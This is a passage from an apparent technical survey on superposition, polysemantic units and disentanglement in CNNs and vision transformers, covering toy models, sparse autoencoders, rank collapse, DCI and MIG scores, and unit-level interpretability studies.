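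The same pattern appeared on a larger scale with two sets of ten correlated concepts in ten dimensions. Directions within each set were nearly perpendicular to each other, and nearly all the overlap was between concepts from different sets. Concepts that rarely occur together are therefore the easiest to superpose, because interference matters little when the concept it would disturb is absent.

This makes superposition hard to detect from unit correlation. In the pentagon example, if the five concepts are independent and have equal variance, the two units have a correlation of exactly 0 and a participation ratio of 2. These are the best possible scores, even though the units hold five concepts. The result is the same if no two concepts ever appear together, because the five vectors add up to zero.

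Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that correlated concepts complicate this account, using a similar network and more realistic data. Their concepts were the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding words like "the", and each input recorded which words appeared in a passage. With only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions, which formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

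Interference between related words can be useful. The presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so if their directions are similar, each helps to reconstruct the other. Similar directions also let the network use smaller weights. Giving each of *n* concepts a separate direction of length 1 makes the squared weights add up to about *n*, but if the data vary mostly along *m* directions, a network can reconstruct them well with squared weights that add up to only *m*. In a smaller experiment with 12 concepts arranged in a cycle, like the months, the network arranged their directions in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten.

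Researchers usually train both ViTs and modern CNNs with weight decay, so either will probably show some clustering. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes a ViT in which weight decay alone effectively reduced the number of dimensions available to the classification layer. A high cosine between two concept directions may therefore mean that the network has too few dimensions to keep them apart, or that the concepts are related, and the cosine alone cannot distinguish these cases. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, call the first incidental interference and the second structural interference, and their example of the structural kind is the days of the week.

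### Capacity and the spectrum of a layer

Why do some concepts get a whole dimension, others a fraction and others nothing? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a budgeting problem. They define the capacity of a concept as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

which is the same quantity as feature dimensionality, with the numerator and denominator both multiplied by $\|W_i\|^2$. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all concepts can add up to at most the number of dimensions. For independent concepts of equal variance, capacity is also the squared correlation between a concept's true strength and the strength one reads off along its direction. In the pentagon this correlation is $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63.

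Training should move capacity to wherever it reduces the loss most. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every concept that has a fraction of a dimension. A concept gets a full dimension if adding capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even at a full dimension, and it gets nothing if adding capacity would reduce the loss by less even at zero. If returns increase with capacity, every concept gets either a full dimension or nothing, so there is no superposition.

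Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that learns a weighted sum of squared inputs. The answer depends on each concept's importance $v_i$ and on the kurtosis *k* of the inputs, which rises with sparsity. For *k* above 3,

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. The threshold λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. A concept more important than λ gets a dimension to itself, and one less important than 2λ/(*k* − 1) gets nothing. Suppose that each input is present 5% of the time, with values spread evenly around zero. Its kurtosis is then 36, and all concepts with between about 6% and 100% of the threshold importance share dimensions. If the inputs are always present, the kurtosis is 1.8 and no concept shares.

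The paper also reports that polysemanticity is more common in some architectures than in others. This isn't evidence about CNNs and ViTs, because the paper includes neither convolution nor attention. It compares two toy models, each with three different nonlinearities. One is the compression model of Elhage and colleagues, and the other adds up its hidden units to compute a single output. With six concepts in three dimensions, the compression model kept a concept in superposition even when that concept was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, but the other model did not.

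The two models also differed in how many concepts overlapped. Scherlis and colleagues proved that if a layer uses all its capacity, its concepts fall into blocks, and concepts in different blocks are at right angles. The compression model tended to form many small blocks, such as opposite pairs, so with a suitable choice of axes each unit would mix only a few concepts. The model with a single output formed one large block, so every unit would mix many concepts.

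Ivanov and colleagues study the same blocks through the eigenvalues of the matrix $F = WW^T$, which has a row and column for each dimension of the layer and does not depend on the order of the concepts. In their example, a three-dimensional layer holds five concept vectors of length 1. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. $F$ has an eigenvalue of 1.5 for each dimension of the plane and 2 for the axis. Each concept's dimensionality is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue of the eigenspace it lies in, which gives 2/3 for each concept in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair. If a concept spans several eigenspaces, the divisor is the average of their eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the concept's squared length in each eigenspace.

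Ivanov and colleagues also trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 concepts and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In nearly all of them, the concepts' dimensionalities added up to roughly the number of dimensions, which indicates that the layer used its full capacity. The theorems about blocks assume full capacity use, but it has so far been confirmed only in toy models. The theorem that each concept belongs to a single eigenvalue under this assumption largely restates the result from 2022. The measure of how a concept is spread over the eigenvalues is new and applies to any weight matrix.

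For uncorrelated concepts of equal variance, *F* is proportional to the covariance matrix of the layer's units. The participation ratio in the example with five concepts is therefore about 2.9 out of a possible 3, which does not reveal that the layer is in superposition. Detecting superposition requires finding the concepts.

### Estimating concept directions with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually find concept directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on a layer's activations. In a sense, the SAE runs the toy model backwards, starting with the compressed vector and looking for a longer list of concept strengths, mostly zeros, that could have produced it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied an SAE to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their version works as follows.

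One first runs many inputs through the network, records the activation vector *a* at each token and rescales these vectors to a standard average length. The SAE's encoder then computes a strength for every entry in a large dictionary,

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot a + c_i)$$

where $e_i$ is a learned vector and $c_i$ a learned bias. Next, the decoder tries to rebuild the activation vector from these strengths:

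$$\hat a = c_0 + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to minimise

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

averaged over the recorded vectors. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. The factor $\|d_i\|$ prevents the SAE from avoiding the penalty with tiny strengths and very long decoder vectors. After training, one rescales each $d_i$ to length 1 and treats it as the direction of a concept. The cosine between two of these vectors is then an estimate of how much the two concepts overlap.

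Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the same layer. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the entries, respectively, were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This leaves about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live entries, so the number of concepts found depends heavily on the size of the dictionary.

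### Why the cosines depend on the settings

Dictionary size limits how separate the directions can be. The dimensionalities sum to at most the number of dimensions, so on a 768-unit layer their average is at most 0.096 for an 8,000-entry dictionary and 0.024 for a 32,000-entry one. A larger dictionary may also split one concept into several finer ones, such as "dog" into breeds, and these would probably have similar directions.

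Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on a small network trained on an artificial task with a limited number of meaningful concepts. Their count of concepts levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but continued to rise when the penalty was weak, because the SAE kept splitting the same concepts into smaller pieces.

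Making an SAE too sparse can also create overlap that the network doesn't have. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from five concepts at exact right angles. On average, two concepts were present in each input, and the first concept was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE that used an average of two entries per input recovered all five directions. When the average was limited to 1.8, the SAE's directions for the other four concepts each included a positive component of the first concept's direction. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

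Training favours these mistakes because they can lower reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE restricted to five entries had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same restriction. Allowing too many entries also produced mixed directions, though many of the others were correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the sparsity by looking at the cosines themselves. For a dictionary of *h* entries, they compute the mean absolute cosine over all pairs:

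$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

In their toy models, this was lowest when the SAE used the correct number of entries. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, the sparsity their method chose matched the one that gave the best results on a separate test of concept detection. They also found that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

Allowing the same number of active dictionary entries for a CNN and a ViT can bias the comparison. If one layer typically has 10 concepts present at each position and the other has 40, a limit of 20 would distort both dictionaries in different ways. Trying a range of limits for each network would be better. Layer width also affects the comparison. Random directions have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.029 in 768 dimensions and 0.018 in 2,048, so a narrower layer can seem more entangled even if its directions overlap no more than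 random ones. Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy of each network would give a more realistic baseline than random directions.

### Measurements in vision models

Bereska and colleagues also offer a way to measure superposition without using cosines. They add up the activity of each SAE entry over many inputs and divide by the total activity of all entries, which gives a share $p_i$ for each. From these shares they compute the number of "effective features" and divide it by the number of units *N*:

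$$F_{\text{eff}} = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F_{\text{eff}}}{N}$$

Four equally active entries count as four effective features. If one entry has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, the four together count as about 2.6. A ψ above 1 is supposed to indicate superposition. On 100 toy models that compressed 20 concepts into five units, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value computed from the true weights.

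The measure depends on how evenly the SAE's entries are active, not on the angles between them, which is a drawback for measuring overlap. Rare concepts, which the toy model superposes most readily, also add little to the count. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing values only between networks measured with identical SAE settings.

Their vision experiments used small CNNs and ResNet-18, and treated every image position as a separate observation. They tested whether adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, reduces superposition. In small networks that distinguished only two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features, but with ten classes it could lower the number by up to 60%. Wider versions of ResNet-18 gained more features from adversarial training than narrower ones did. A difference of this size between a CNN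 and a ViT could therefore easily come from differences in their training or width.

In another experiment, dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Earlier work had found that dropout makes units *more* polysemantic, because a network protects a concept by spreading it over several units. Superposition can therefore decrease while polysemanticity increases. Bereska and colleagues also measured a small language model, in which attention layers had the fewest effective features and MLPs the most. This may only mean that attention layers carry less information, and the comparison did not include a convolutional network.

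Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tested for interference less directly in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*. They placed several types of convolutional block in the same overall network, then added an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each channel by its softmax across channels. SoLU amplifies the strongest channels and suppresses weak ones, so they expected networks that rely on interference to lose accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks with blocks from MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 lost nearly 50%, while ConvNeXt lost about 1%.

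The type of normalisation also mattered. Networks with the MobileNeXt block lost 42% with batch norm but only 4% with layer norm. CNNs can evidently differ greatly from one another, so the result of a comparison with a ViT may depend on the choice of CNN.

It is less clear that these losses measure superposition, because SoLU would also harm a network in which every channel carried one concept but many weak channels were needed at once. Hollard and colleagues measured overlap separately, with a score from 0 to 1 that compares the activations of pairs of channels on an image. The score is therefore closer to the cosine similarity that Woo and colleagues used for ConvNeXt V2 than to a cosine between concept directions. By this score, the channels of the unmodified MobileNetV3 were mostly close to orthogonal, although it was among the networks that SoLU damaged most. None of the networks used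 attention.

The most detailed measurements of concept directions in a ViT come from Fel, Wang and colleagues' *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025). They trained an SAE with 32,000 dictionary entries on a 768-dimensional layer of DINOv2, a ViT trained on unlabeled images. The SAE used eight entries per token and explained more than 88% of the variance. Ordinary SAEs tend to find different directions each time they are trained, so they required every entry to be a weighted average of real activation vectors.

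The directions were further from orthogonal than those of an ideally spread-out dictionary. Some pairs pointed in almost opposite directions and seemed to represent two ends of one scale, while other directions formed clusters. The 100 most important concepts for a task such as estimating depth were also more similar to one another than randomly chosen concepts were. This arrangement looks more like the clustered word directions of Prieto and colleagues than like evenly spaced polygons. Some of the clustering may come from the SAE itself, because its directions are averages of real activations and so share whatever those activations have in common.

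Fel and colleagues suspect that single directions may be the wrong way to describe concepts in a ViT. Because each attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the outputs of several heads are added together, they propose that a token is a sum of such averages. One average might place the token near "rabbit" among animals, and another might place it near "brown" among colours. A concept would then be a bounded region of the activation space, and the cosine between two directions could be a poor measure of how well the network separates the two concepts. The argument does not apply directly to CNNs, because convolution weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

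## Reasons to expect attention to separate concepts, and tests with known factors

If a ViT's token is a sum of weighted averages, as Fel and colleagues suggest, attention could either help or hurt the separation of concepts, depending on the weights. Averaging can combine evidence from related patches, but it can also blend unrelated ones.

### Weights that depend on the image

Suppose a layer has two units, one for "dog" and one for "car", and an image has two patches. One patch shows only a dog and has the token (1, 0), and the other shows only a car and has the token (0, 1). Ignore the skip connection and the head's fixed matrix for now, so that attention does nothing but average. If each token gives weight 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to the other, the results are

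$$0.9\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) = (0.9,\,0.1), \qquad 0.1\,(1,0) + 0.9\,(0,1) = (0.1,\,0.9)$$

and it is still obvious which patch showed the dog. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, both tokens become (0.5, 0.5) and that information is gone. A difference of about 2.2 between the two attention scores is enough to produce the 0.9 and 0.1.

In another photo, both patches might belong to the same dog, with its face in one and some ambiguous fur in the other, giving the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 0). Equal weights are now better, because both tokens become (0.5, 0) and the fur counts as dog. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the fur would only reach (0.1, 0). Attention can use unequal weights for the photo with the car and equal weights for this one. A convolution has to use the same weights for both, so it either blends the dog with the car or leaves the fur almost unlabelled. (This is a restriction on a single layer.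 Several convolutions with ReLUs between them can treat the two photos differently.)

Blending matters more when objects have several properties. An equal average of a red dog and a blue car is the same as an equal average of a blue dog and a red car, so no later layer could recover from the averaged token which object was red.

However, keeping objects apart leaves fewer concepts present in each token, and in the toy models of superposition, sparser inputs led to more concepts sharing dimensions. If trained networks behave similarly, attention that separates objects well could increase superposition.

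Heads can also specialise. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) split each token in two ViTs into a part common to the whole layer, a part that depends only on position, and a remainder, which they call content. They measured how much the comparison of queries with keys drew on each part. Content accounted for most of this comparison in both ViTs, and individual heads tended to compare content with content, content with position, or position with position. But "content" includes features as different as fur and wheels, so a head could count as specialised while handling hundreds of concepts. The analysis did not include a CNN.

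*Unraveling Attention via Convex Duality* (Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues, 2022) gives a more formal argument. It rewrites the training of a single attention layer without the softmax as a convex problem, in which every local optimum is also global. In this form, the layer has a term for every pair of units, scaled by the sum over patches of the product of the two units' activations. If that sum is zero in every image for every pair with one unit in each of two groups, training removes all the terms for those pairs.

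This looks like a reason for attention to keep unrelated concepts apart, but it holds only if earlier layers have already separated them. For units that are never negative, the condition means units from different groups are never active in the same patch. The terms that remain also apply to the whole token, so the layer can still combine both groups in its output.

### Mixing positions is different from mixing units

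These arguments are mostly about which positions hold information about an object. Whether a *unit* is clean is a separate matter. Let the rows of *X* be the tokens, let *A* contain the attention weights, and let *U* be a rotation that turns clean units into mixed ones. For any given weights,

$$A(XU) = (AX)U$$

so it makes no difference whether one averages the tokens before or after mixing the units. In the example, the dog unit is still a dog unit with either set of weights. Had the two units carried dog + car and dog − car, averaging would have preserved that just as well. The fixed matrices and the MLP determine the axes.

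Specialised heads don't change this, because the layer adds their outputs into one vector. Cirrincione (2026) argues in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that later layers cannot recover each head's contribution from the sum. That seems too strong as a general claim, since heads can write to different directions, but the architecture doesn't require them to.

### Rank collapse

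Repeated averaging makes tokens more alike. With fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1, each layer multiplies the difference between the two tokens by 0.8, so about 11% of it remains after ten layers. Real attention computes new weights at every layer, and Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that this can make the tokens converge much faster.

Their argument splits the tokens into a vector that they all share and a residual *R*, which contains the differences between them. When the differences are small, every token has nearly the same attention pattern and therefore receives nearly the same average. The patterns themselves differ only by an amount proportional to $R^2$, because *R* enters the scores once through the queries and once through the keys. These small differences in pattern then multiply differences in the values, which are proportional to *R*.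 For a single head this gives

$$\|R_{\text{new}}\| \le \frac{4\,\|W_{QK}\|\,\|W_V\|}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|R\|^3$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices and $W_V$ is the value matrix. If the fraction equals 1, a residual of 0.5 shrinks to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. A matrix with identical rows has rank 1, hence the name rank collapse.

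The theorem applies to attention without skip connections. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three trained language models, the tokens quickly became nearly identical, but they did not in the intact models. In theory, MLPs also slow the collapse, but they did not visibly do so in this experiment, perhaps because removing the skip connections gave them inputs unlike those they were trained on.

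Cirrincione goes further and proves that skip connections alone prevent an exact collapse for almost every input. On this account, the MLP is still needed because it creates directions outside the span of the original tokens, which attention cannot do. Exact rank doesn't show how close the tokens are to collapse, though. If each layer in the example adds its input to the 0.9 and 0.1 average, the rank stays at 2, but the difference between the tokens still shrinks by 10% per layer relative to their sum.

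The position of layer norm also matters. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes rank collapse as the key failure of transformers that normalise after each residual addition. The original transformer did this, but a standard ViT does not.

Partial collapse seems to occur in trained ViTs. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found groups of tokens in them with a cosine similarity of 1. This may be harmless if those patches all show the same blank sky. Some smoothing may even be useful. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) disputes the usual view that smoothing is a defect.

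Rank collapse shows that attention has no built-in tendency to keep objects apart. A convolution can sharpen the contrast between neighbouring patches with a negative weight, but softmax weights are always positive, so attention needs its fixed matrices and the skip connection to do the same. Rank collapse concerns similarity between tokens, however, so it isn't direct evidence of correlated or polysemantic units.

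### Attention can reproduce any convolution

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer with enough heads can compute exactly what a convolution computes. The construction assigns each head one offset Δ, such as "one pixel to the left", and sets the query and key weights for image content to zero. The score between two pixels then depends only on the offset δ between them:

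$$\text{score} = -\alpha\,\|\delta - \Delta\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

As α grows, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the pixel at offset Δ. The head multiplies that pixel's vector by a fixed matrix, which can equal the matrix that the convolution uses for the same offset. A 3×3 convolution has nine such matrices, so the outputs of nine heads can add up to the convolution's output.

The proof assumes that the attention scores include a separate term for relative position, and the number of entries in each head limits how many output channels the layer can reproduce. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the proof from pixels to patches and showed that nine heads are necessary and sufficient for the usual kernel and patch sizes. This construction does not cover ViTs whose only position information is a vector added to each patch at the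 start.

It follows that if a convolutional layer has correlated units, polysemantic units or superposition, some attention layer has exactly the same ones. Replacing convolution with attention therefore can't guarantee less entanglement of any kind. The proof doesn't show that attention is worse either, because the amount of entanglement depends on training, and the same heads could learn something other than convolution.

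Cordonnier and colleagues also trained networks with six attention layers on CIFAR-10. In the early layers, the heads learned to attend to a grid of pixels around the one they were updating, much as in the proof. The most accurate attention network matched the 93.8% accuracy of a ResNet-18, but its attention weights depended only on position, whereas the argument for attention relies on weights that depend on content. Adding content-dependent weights to another position-only network lowered its accuracy from 91.8% to 87.1%. The researchers suspect that the extra parameters made training harder.

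### Scoring units against known factors

Mechanism alone doesn't settle the question, so measurements are needed. These are easiest to make on artificial images whose generating factors are known. Shapes3D, for example, contains rendered images of an object in a room. Six factors determine each image: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's shape, size and orientation. A representation is disentangled if separate units encode separate factors.

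A common measure is the DCI disentanglement score (DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). In the version that *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses, one trains a classifier to predict each factor from all the units and records how important each unit was for each prediction. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of unit *i* for factor *j*, and let *M* be the number of factors. Each unit's importances become shares, and the score is 1 minus their entropy:

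$$p_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_{ij} \log_M p_{ij}$$

The overall score averages the units' scores, weighting each by the unit's share of the total importance. A unit that matters for only one factor scores 1. With two factors, a unit with importances (0.9, 0.1) scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, and a unit with importances (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.

The score depends on the number of factors, *M*, because the logarithm has base *M*. On Shapes3D, which has six factors, a unit that mixes two equally and ignores the other four still scores 0.61. A DCI of about 0.6 on that dataset can therefore mean that the typical unit is polysemantic.

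The mutual information gap (MIG) starts from the factors instead of the units. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor $v_j$, one finds the two units that have the most mutual information with it and subtracts the lower value from the higher:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{I_{(1)j} - I_{(2)j}}{H(v_j)}$$

Here $I_{(1)j}$ and $I_{(2)j}$ are the two values, and $H(v_j)$ is the factor's entropy, or total uncertainty. If shape has an entropy of 2 bits and the two most informative units have 1.5 and 0.3 bits of information about it, its gap is 0.6.

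The DCI disentanglement score penalises polysemantic units but MIG does not, so the two can disagree completely. For example, if *a* and *b* are independent factors that are each 0 or 1, one unit might output 2*a* + *b* while the others carry no information about either factor. That unit determines both factors exactly, so MIG is 1, the best possible score. Its DCI disentanglement score is 0, because it is equally important for both factors. MIG can also be low when no unit is polysemantic. If two units both copy *a* exactly, the gap for *a* is 0.

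DCI scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* uses gradient-boosted trees to predict the factors, while *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) describes using linear classifiers. Neither DCI nor MIG tests for superposition, since a handful of factors easily fits into a layer with more units.

### Why training alone does not separate factors

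Much of the research on disentanglement uses variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder that compresses an image into a short vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. It is trained with a penalty that limits how much information the vector carries. Researchers hoped that stronger penalties would make each unit of the vector represent one factor, without labels.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that separating the factors using only unlabelled data is impossible in general. As in the earlier examples with rotated axes, if the factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images from the mixed vector as from the clean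 one, so the two vectors cannot be told apart from unlabelled images. The theorem covers any independent factors with a continuous distribution and gives infinitely many ways to mix them so that every unit depends on every factor.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*, summarise the result as showing that penalties are insufficient and that success requires assumptions built into both the models and the data.

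Attention could be such an assumption, but it is not the only candidate. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), for instance, reports that arranging a VAE's hidden variables in a hierarchy substantially improved all three components of DCI.

### Slots and cross-attention

Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses attention to separate objects. The network has a few vectors called slots, each meant to end up describing one object. In ordinary attention, each query's weights over the tokens add up to 1, so two queries can both draw heavily on the same token. In slot attention, each token's weights over the slots add up to 1 instead. If a token's scores for two slots are 2 and 0, its weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network then updates each slot from its share of the tokens and repeats the process a few times.

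This encourages the slots to divide the image between them, but an ordinary ViT has neither the small number of slots nor the competition between them. The original model also applied slot attention to features from a CNN. Its success is therefore evidence for a bottleneck with competition, and doesn't show that an attention-based encoder separates concepts better than a convolutional one. Slot attention also doesn't make each unit represent a single concept. Yang and colleagues point out that in later slot-based models, separating objects doesn't separate an object's attributes, such as shape and colour.

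They tried to separate attributes instead. In their model, a CNN turns the image into 20 numbers, and a separate small network turns each number into a "concept token". A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, then reconstructs the image. At every position it uses cross-attention, with queries from the noisy image and keys and values from the concept tokens. The softmax therefore compares the concept tokens, each meant to represent one factor, with one another. In a ViT's self-attention, the softmax compares patches rather than the units within a patch.

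On Shapes3D, the full model had a DCI of 0.969. When Yang and colleagues replaced cross-attention with a method that joins the concept tokens into one vector and uses it to adjust the decoder's features, the score fell to 0.637. It fell to 0.178 when they kept cross-attention but replaced the diffusion model with an ordinary decoder.

Cross-attention clearly helped, but it was not enough. Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to an information bottleneck in diffusion, where noise limits how much the decoder can learn from the image at each step. But their test changed more than the noise, because the ordinary decoder also lacked half of the diffusion network and its skip connections. Another of their tests supports the idea that a bottleneck matters. When the CNN produced the concept tokens directly, without first reducing each one to a single number, DCI fell to 0.900.

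In this experiment, DCI scored the output of a convolutional encoder. Attention was in the decoder, and the alternative to it was not convolution. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the way a decoder reads a representation can make its units cleaner, but it does not compare attention-based and convolutional hidden layers.

Later work has the same limitation. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) builds its assumption into the training objective, which uses composite images made from parts of different representations. The table lists DCI scores for this method, Yang and colleagues' method, FactorVAE (a VAE with an added penalty for dependence between units), and DisDiff (an earlier diffusion model).

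| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.611 | 0.240 | 0.161 |
| DisDiff | 0.723 | 0.337 | 0.232 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.969 | 0.685 | 0.279 |
| *Modular Compositional Bias* | 0.837 | 0.458 | 0.365 |

The model with cross-attention did best on two of the datasets, and the model trained with the new objective did best on Cars3D. Yang and colleagues consider the Cars3D scores less reliable because the dataset's labels omit factors such as colour. No two of these models differ only in whether they use attention or convolution, so the differences in their scores cannot be attributed to attention.

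*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) also feeds factor tokens to an image generator through cross-attention. It varied the number of tokens from 10 to 30. With more tokens, completeness, which measures how concentrated each factor is in a few components, fell on Shapes3D and a version of MPI3D but rose on Cars3D. The size of the bottleneck can evidently change a DCI score even when the type of attention stays the same. This test did not include a convolutional network for comparison either.

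### Photographs with several objects

Researchers usually know where the objects are in an ordinary photograph, but not all the factors behind the image. They can still test whether a network keeps information about different objects separate. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a simple probe to predict from two tokens whether their patches belonged to the same object. A probe that always answered "no" would have been right 72.6% of the time.

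The probe reached 90.2% on a large DINOv2 model, 84.2% on a ViT trained on labels and 82.9% on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. It reached only 76.3% on MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images. All four are ViTs, so attention does not guarantee that a network learns which patches belong together, and the training task makes a large difference. The probe also did better when it combined units than when it treated each one separately, which suggests that the information is spread over many units.

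Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal tracks individual objects less closely than these accuracies suggest. For large objects in DINOv3, the probability that the probe linked two patches of the same object fell from 0.74 for close neighbours to 0.50 for the most distant pairs. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. This gap was about half as large when the cosine similarity between tokens was thresholded instead. So a ViT may well separate a dog from a car but partly merge two dogs.

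Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) include a comparison with a CNN in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*. They selected photos that contained, for example, either a cat or a dog, together with a chair, bench, bed or couch. They balanced the combinations so that the type of furniture did not predict the animal. Then they trained linear probes to identify each object from the tokens at its own location and from those at the other object's location. If a probe can identify the animal from a chair's tokens, information about the animal has spread into them.

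This happened in every network, but less in a CLIP model with a ResNet than in the ViTs. In the last layer, tokens from one object could be used to identify the main object elsewhere in the photo with 88% accuracy in the ViT and 80% in the ResNet. For the secondary object, accuracy was 60% in the ViT and 59% in the ResNet. Khajuria and colleagues attribute the difference to information moving less freely between positions in a CNN.

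That explanation fits how attention works, and the comparison is fairer than most because CLIP has ResNet and ViT versions trained with the same objective. But the networks differed in size, and it is unclear whether the quoted ViT figures come from CLIP or from the ViT trained on labels. Another limitation is that the probes measure how information spreads across positions. A chair's token could contain information about a dog in a unit that responds only to dogs. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that attention keeps objects in separate tokens, but it doesn't show that units in attention-based networks are more polysemantic.

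## Published comparisons of how many concepts one unit carries

Finding out whether units are polysemantic requires examining them individually, and only a few studies have done this for both CNNs and ViTs. One compares the images that activate each unit most, others test how well people or a program can predict a unit's activation, and another counts how many units are needed to reproduce a network's answer.

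### Scoring a unit by its top images

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a second network to score units automatically. For each unit, they find the few dozen test images that activate it most and crop each image to the part that matters for the unit. The second network, a vision model (DINOv2 for the scores below), then turns each crop into a vector. The vectors of two crops have a high cosine similarity if DINOv2 represents their contents as alike.

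Write $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ for the vectors of a unit's *n* crops. The unit's clarity is their average similarity:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

A clear unit is one whose top images share an obvious theme. To measure polysemanticity, Dreyer and colleagues sort the crops into two groups with a clustering algorithm and add up the vectors in each group. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two sums,

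$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(s_1, s_2)$$

Suppose a unit's top images show cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the clustering separates them. If the two sums have a cosine of 0.3, the polysemanticity is 0.7. If all the images showed dogs and the sums had a cosine of 0.95, the polysemanticity would be 0.05.

A third score, redundancy, compares units with one another. It averages each unit's crop vectors into a single vector $\vartheta_k$ and finds the most similar other unit. For *m* units,

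$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_{j \neq k}\, \cos(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

This tends to rise with the number of units, because a unit in a wide layer has more candidates for a close match.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the scores against the judgments of crowd workers, keeping 218 sets of answers after removing careless ones. In the polysemanticity study, participants saw a unit's top 20 crops and said whether they showed one theme, two, three or more, or none. The computed scores correlated with the human ratings at above 0.74, and the polysemanticity score matched people's answers better than clarity did. In a separate task, participants found the odd one out among three groups of images 85.6% of the time, while picking the two most similar groups by their vectors worked over 97% of the time.

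All the units in these studies came from ResNets, so the human ratings support using the scores to rank units within a ResNet. They don't show that a score of 0.7 means the same thing in a ViT.

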